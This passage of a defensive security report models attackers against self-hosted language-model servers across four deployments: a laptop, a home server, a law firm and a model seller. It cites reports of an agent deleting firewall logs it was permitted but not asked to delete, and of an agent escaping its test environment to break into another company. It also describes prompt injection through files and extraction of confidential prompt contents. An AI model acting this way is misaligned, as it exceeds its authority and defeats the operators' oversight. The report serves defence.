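The twelve-hour figure comes from a single case on one company's decoys, and an earlier attack elsewhere could have gone unseen, so it is not a general measure of how much time operators have. Other flaws have also been attacked quickly. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers tried to exploit a flaw in LiteLLM within days of its disclosure on 10 April 2026. An operator who installs updates once a month would be late in both cases.

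### Sorting the senders

| Sender | Main goal | Skill shown | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSRF testers | Servers that will connect to an outside address | Low, with ready-made tools | Similar tools; researchers or criminals |
| The two addresses that GreyNoise recorded | Working models, especially paid ones | Moderate | A link from one address to a reseller; little about the other |
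| The reseller | Money from selling access | Moderate, mainly in organisation | An alias and a website, but no legal name |
| Users of attack tools | A free and anonymous model | Low to high, from borrowed tools to a self-written one | One possible GitHub account; one developer or team behind Sysdig's four sessions |
| Akamai's miners | Processor time | Crude entry, careful malware | Nobody identified |
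| LiteLLM intruders | Provider keys, then mining | High where they used the gateway's own database or memory | A likely way in, but no named attacker in Microsoft's case |
| NadMesh's operator | Cloud keys and access tokens | High, especially in automation | One connected operation, operator unknown |
| LMDeploy intruder | Cloud keys and internal services | Moderate to high | One address, possibly a proxy |

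The skill ratings are judgements based on what each sender did, so they may underrate a skilled person who used simple methods because they were enough. The goals also overlap. An intruder looking for processor time may find a provider's key and sell it, and a tester who only lists models may pass that list to somebody else.

For most operators, knowing what an attacker wants is more useful than knowing who the attacker is. Someone who wants to generate text for free will usually leave the files alone, but someone who wants keys may need only a few minutes to take them. Both may start by sending the same greeting, so an operator cannot tell them apart from the first request.

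### Attackers whom decoys do not see

Decoys catch people who try every address far more often than those who choose a victim. If 20,000 model servers are exposed and ten are decoys, a program that visits them all will reach every decoy. An attacker who picks one server at random has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a decoy, and an attacker who wants a particular company's documents has almost no chance.

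Decoys also have no real users, and some attacks depend on them. An employee who wants to read a colleague's prompts will use the company's real server. A customer who wants to slow down a competitor or measure the timing of a shared cache needs other customers on the same machine. None of the cases above describes a spy, a rival company or a dishonest employee, but honeypots and intrusion reports would rarely reveal one.

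Even among people who scan the internet, the records overrepresent the less careful. NadMesh blacklists an address after ten deployments that produce no result, treating it as a decoy. Operators who do this will gradually disappear from the records, leaving the careless ones. Decoys that imitate a model can also fail a visitor's test question. If the visitor then leaves, the record shows only a harmless greeting, not what would have followed on a real server. The large share of harmless requests may therefore understate how many visitors had further plans.

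Microsoft's and Darktrace's intrusion reports avoid some of these problems because they describe attacks on real machines. But Microsoft and Darktrace found those attacks with monitoring products that companies pay for. Someone running Ollama on a rented machine seldom has such a product and may never learn of a break-in.

Almost all of these reporters sell protection against the attacks they describe, which probably affects which cases they publish and what they call them. GreyNoise counts a session as an attack even if the visitor only says "hi", and Zenity describes requests that never went beyond a connection test as the use of a weapon. Their commercial interest does not make their logs false, and GreyNoise's and Pillar's records support each other. Elzer and colleagues, who work at a university, found the same broad pattern of much searching and fewer attempts to do harm. Their study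 is the best check on the companies' accounts, although it also relied on decoys and has the same limitations.

An organisation can gather some of the missing evidence itself by placing a decoy model server on its internal network. Only employees, their programs and intruders already inside the network could reach it. The organisation would have to tell its security staff and exclude its own scanners. Even a few unexplained requests could then show that somebody inside was looking for models to use or keys to steal.

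## Attacker models for four kinds of deployment

Honeypots miss some attackers, such as dishonest employees and spies. To plan for these attackers, an operator has to combine the honeypot records with experiments, general figures on data theft, and reasoning about who could gain what.

Official advice leaves operators to work out their own attacker models. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), by the US National Security Agency and six other agencies, addresses organisations that run models made by others, especially where the threat and the value are high. It tells them to fit their security measures to their own threat profile and to require a threat model from the system's main developer, but Ollama 0.9.0 came without one.

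### A developer's laptop

Suppose a developer runs a public model on a laptop using Ollama's default settings, and connects it to a coding assistant that can edit files and use the terminal. The laptop also holds keys to the company's code and cloud account.

Hostile input can arrive through a web page, a downloaded model or a file that the assistant reads. Researchers have demonstrated all three routes but have not measured how often attackers use them. Malware already on the laptop can usually steal the keys without going through the server.

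*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates a coding assistant with repository and terminal access as high risk, because instructions in a file can lead the assistant to change code or run commands. It gives the same rating to a company assistant that searches private documents. One person's laptop running a coding assistant can therefore need as much care as a shared server.

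The developer should secure the assistant first. Running it in a container with one project and no cloud keys limits the damage from a hostile file. Requiring approval for each command also helps, although someone who approves dozens an hour may stop reading them. The server needs little more than its loopback address, timely updates and models from the original publisher. Running it under a restricted account is an easy extra precaution. OpenVINO's container, for example, starts the server under an account without elevated rights on the host, and the operator can make the container's files read-only.

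Much of the official advice solves problems that a single user does not have:

- The NSA recommends that two people control access to model weights, and that a hardware security module (a device that guards encryption keys) protect them. Neither makes sense for weights that anyone can download.
- Quotas and separate caches have no second user to protect.
- A login at a proxy adds little while the server listens only on the loopback address, unless other people have accounts on the laptop.
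- Encrypted hardware that hides prompts from the machine's operator is pointless when the operator wrote them.

The developer should keep one item from the list: comparing a model file's fingerprint with the publisher's. This takes one command and shows whether anyone has altered the file since publication.

### A home server opened for remote use

Suppose somebody has a desktop computer with a good graphics card and wants to use its models from a phone. They set Ollama to listen on every network interface and configure the home router to forward port 11434 to the computer.

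The evidence is strongest for this case, because it closely resembles the decoys. Testers, resellers, users of attack tools and intruders can all connect directly. They want computing power, paid cloud access or keys. They may also be able to use the pull function to probe other devices in the house, such as a storage drive.

The owner's best defence is to stop strangers from connecting at all. With a virtual private network (VPN), the phone joins the home network over an encrypted connection, and the router no longer needs to forward the port. That leaves the attackers from the laptop case, plus other devices in the house and anyone who steals the phone. A sensible order is:

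1. Delete the forwarding rule, check the model list for traces of strangers, and replace the computer's keys if there are any.
2. Set up a VPN. If that is impractical, use a proxy that encrypts traffic, requires a login and forwards only the chat endpoints.
3. Sign out of cloud services the server does not need, and run it under a restricted account or in a container.
4. Block the server's outgoing connections, except to the model registry while downloading.

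With a VPN, the last two steps are less urgent. An owner who uses the proxy instead should complete all four, because the proxy is still reachable from the internet and someone may guess or steal the password.

### A law firm's server for 200 staff

A law firm might run vLLM on its own machine, with a chat page and an assistant that searches client files and adds passages to the prompt. To an attacker, the text in these prompts is worth far more than the server's computing power, since it may reveal a planned takeover or the lowest offer a client would accept.

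General breach figures suggest that an attacker is more likely to be an outsider than one of the 200 staff who can log in. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. In professional services, the sector that includes law firms, 97% of the 2,558 breaches involved outsiders and 3% involved insiders. Across all sectors, just under 4% of breaches involved misuse of access (Verizon, 2026). Convenience was a motive in 60% of those cases, for example when employees emailed files home to keep working. Money was a motive in 33%, and grudges and espionage in 4% each.

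These figures may be too low, because insiders use access that their employer gave them, which makes them hard to detect. The figures also do not show whether any case involved a model server. There is therefore little evidence about staff who attack such servers, and most of it comes from experiments, such as the timing attack that could reveal whether a colleague has uploaded a particular contract.

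A curious employee may not need a timing attack if the assistant will answer questions about other people's cases. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (Bhatt, Rajore and Aggarwal, 2025) demonstrates attacks that extract confidential data from assistants that do not enforce access rights. The risk is greatest when the search program can read every file and only the model is expected to withhold confidential material. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) describes such an assistant, with a standing instruction not to reveal confidential information. The secret may already be in the prompt when the model processes that instruction, so the attacker only has to get the model to repeat it.

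Bhatt and colleagues argue that only fixed access rules, applied to both search and fine-tuning, reliably prevent these leaks. For search, such a rule lets a document d into the prompt only if

P ⊆ R(d).

The assistant can use a document only if everyone who will see the answer is allowed to read it. If a partner and a trainee share a chat, it can use only the files that both may read. Fine-tuning is more restrictive, because a model may repeat anything it was trained on. If 40 people may read one client's files, 25 may read another's, and six may read both, only those six could safely use a model trained on both sets. The firm would do better to keep client files out of training and let the assistant search them.

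An outsider who takes over a colleague's computer is a more likely thief than the colleague. Verizon describes a common method in which attackers flood an employee's inbox with spam, then contact the employee on Microsoft Teams, pretend to be the help desk and ask for access to the desktop. They could then open the firm's assistant and ask it for the most sensitive documents. A login would not stop them, because the requests would come from the employee's own account and computer. Limits on what each lawyer can search would reduce how much they could steal.

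Such an intruder may also look for an administrator's password. In one set of incidents that Verizon studied, 20% involved copying credentials from Windows memory. An administrator who manages the model server from an everyday computer may leave a password there. The NSA recommends that administrators use separate, specially protected computers and confirm each login with a second factor.

Automated agents can also misuse valid credentials. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on agents with its counterparts in four other countries. ASD's ACSC, the Australian co-author, gives the invented example of an employee who asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee is not allowed to delete the logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them. At a law firm, the equivalent might be a filing agent that can open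 every client's folder.

An agent may cause harm that nobody intends. In *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that an agent working on a cybersecurity test escaped its test environment and broke into another company's systems.

For the law firm, a reasonable order of defences is:

1. Give each person and each agent a separate login at a proxy that forwards only the endpoints they need. Allow only the proxy to connect to the server.
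2. Check the reader's rights before the assistant retrieves a document.
3. Run the server in a restricted container without keys to other systems, and block its outgoing connections.
4. Separate administrators' accounts and computers from the ones they use every day.
5. Turn on separate caches and quotas for each user.
6. Record who used the assistant and which files it retrieved, and keep agents from changing those records.

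The records are most useful when an employee resigns. Verizon reports that reviewing the recent activity of departing staff with sensitive access has uncovered many breaches.

Very strict controls can also backfire, because lawyers may paste client text into a public chatbot if the firm's assistant is slow or refuses too many questions. Verizon found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on work devices, and that 67% of users do so through accounts their employer does not manage.

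### A company that sells access to a fine-tuned model

Suppose a company has fine-tuned a public model on its own collection of insurance claims and sells access to 20 insurers. The insurers compete with each other, and the company's private weights are its main product.

Strangers are a proven threat here, since intruders have taken keys from real gateways and thieves use stolen accounts at paid services. Experiments show that customers can also slow each other down or test guesses about what others have sent. Data may also leak without an attacker. *LLM in the Middle* mentions a case in which problems with open-source components exposed ChatGPT users' names, email addresses and payment details.

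A customer can only imitate the model from its answers, but an employee or intruder with access to the file can copy the model itself. An 8-billion-weight model takes up about 16 GB, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in just over two minutes. The NSA's advice to isolate the weights and require two people for access makes sense for this company. So does its advice to return no more data than a customer needs, which would rule out detailed token scores for most customers.

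Giving each insurer a separate server would prevent timing attacks, mixed-up answers and overload between customers, but it is expensive. Suppose each customer is active 10% of the time, independently of the others, and one graphics card can serve one active customer. More than five of the 20 customers would be active at once only about 1% of the time, so five shared cards would nearly always be enough, while separate servers would need 20. The real gap is likely to be larger, because one card can serve several customers in a batch. The company could offer separate servers to the customers with the most sensitive text and charge them for it.

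Encrypted-hardware isolation protects customers against the seller's own staff and the cloud company that owns the machines. Cohere's *Security Model* describes a commercial example:

1. The customer's program checks evidence from the hardware that the expected software is running, a step called attestation.
2. It encrypts the prompt with a key that only the protected environment can use to decrypt it.
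3. The processor and graphics card keep the prompt hidden from the rest of the machine, including its main operating system.

Cohere says that neither its own operators nor the cloud provider can read the text. It acknowledges that side-channel attacks and deep physical access to the hardware remain risks, that observers can still see the timing and size of requests, and that the infrastructure operator can stop the service. Unlike GIFT, this design puts the model server inside the protected environment. Malicious prompts therefore still reach the server, and a bug in it could expose text.

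The seller's order of defences should therefore begin with its customers and with strangers:

1. Require a login for every endpoint, with a separate key and spending limit for each customer, and install security updates within hours or days.
2. Have the gateway assign each customer a separate cache and quota.
3. Keep provider keys off the model server, restrict its account and block its outgoing connections.
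4. Isolate the weights and require a second person to approve access to them.
5. Offer separate servers to customers with especially sensitive text.
6. Add encrypted hardware if customers need protection from the seller or its cloud provider.

### Competitors and state services

A competitor could open an account with the seller and try to copy its system prompt, imitate its model or slow down its service. The evidence for such attacks comes from experiments rather than recorded cases.

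A competitor may also receive secrets without attacking anything. Verizon reports that managers who take data most often do so for financial benefit at a future employer. For the law firm, a partner who leaves with a client's file may be more dangerous than a rival firm's malicious prompts.

The evidence about state attackers is mostly indirect. Verizon attributes 5% of professional services breaches with a known motive to espionage, and 16% of those in the information sector, which includes software companies. These figures do not separate government spies from commercial ones or show whether the spies used a model server. About a quarter of espionage incidents involved deceiving people. In one method, a supposed recruiter asks a developer to fix code that contains malware, which can then reach a model server on the developer's machine even if the server listens only on a loopback address.

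Spies can also recruit or blackmail staff. Verizon cites data from almost 270,000 work computers, on which about one employee in 500 had opened seriously compromising material. At that rate, the chance that a firm with 200 staff employs at least one such person is

1 − (1 − 1/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

This is the chance that somebody might be open to blackmail, not that anyone has tried it.

AI companies face insider problems too. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports an alleged recording attempt at OpenAI that did not involve an attack on a model server. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers admit that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. A law firm or a small seller is unlikely to do better, but it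 can limit how much any one person can take, which also helps against ordinary thieves.

### What matters besides the number of users

The keys and tools an intruder can reach through a machine can matter more than how many people use it. If an intruder takes over a shared server that holds no credentials, the loss may be limited to the text on it. A laptop that holds keys to a company's live systems could give an intruder access to all of those systems.

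The amount of stored text depends partly on how long the operator keeps it. Suppose the law firm's 200 staff each send 20 prompts a day. An intruder who watches the server for one day sees 4,000 prompts, but if the firm has kept full logs for 60 working days, the intruder can take another 240,000. The NSA recommends logging inputs and outputs and encrypting the logs. A firm with confidential client text could keep full prompts for only a few days, and keep longer records of only the user, the time and the files retrieved. This would leave less for an intruder to steal, but also less evidence for the firm to use after a break-in.

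The operator has to prevent changes to the model's weight file whether the model is public or private. If the model is private, the operator also has to keep the weights secret.

If a bug lets an intruder run code on the server, what they can do next depends on the account the server runs under. With an administrator's account, they may be able to read every file and install programs. An intruder confined to a restricted account can still read prompts inside the server but should need a second flaw to take over the machine.

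| Defence | Attackers it stops or limits | Attackers it does not stop | Who needs it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback binding | Strangers and other devices | Hostile web pages and files, local malware | Laptop owner |
| Login at a proxy | Strangers and unknown devices | Dishonest users, intruders with a colleague's login | Law firm, seller, home owner without a VPN |
| Blocked outgoing connections | People using SSRF or uploading stolen data | Users who read secrets in the model's answers | Home owner, law firm, seller |
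| Restricted account or container | Intruders trying to reach other files and keys | Intruders reading prompts inside the server | Anyone whose machine holds valuable keys |
| Separate servers per customer | Customers who spy on or slow down others | Thieves with a customer's key, the seller's staff | Seller's most sensitive customers |
| Encrypted hardware | Cloud staff and the seller's operators | Senders of malicious prompts that exploit server bugs | Customers who distrust the seller or its cloud provider |

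### Evidence for each attacker

The marks in the table below describe the evidence for each attack, not how dangerous it is. "Observed" means somebody recorded an attempt on a real server or a decoy of a similar kind. "Demonstrated" means researchers carried out the attack or its main step in a test. "Only argued" means the case rests on the attacker's access and motive, and a dash means the attacker has no obvious route or reason.

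| Attacker | Developer's laptop | Open home server | Law firm's server | Seller's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger scanning the internet | – | Observed | – | Observed |
| Hostile web page | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Only argued | – |
| Author of a model file or document | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| Intruder with a trusted computer or stolen key | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Demonstrated | Observed |
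| Curious or hostile staff | – | – | Demonstrated | Only argued |
| Automated agent with valid credentials | Only argued | Only argued | Only argued | Only argued |
| Dishonest customer | – | – | – | Demonstrated |
| Competitor | – | – | Only argued | Demonstrated, using a customer's access |
| State service | Only argued | Only argued | Only argued | Only argued |
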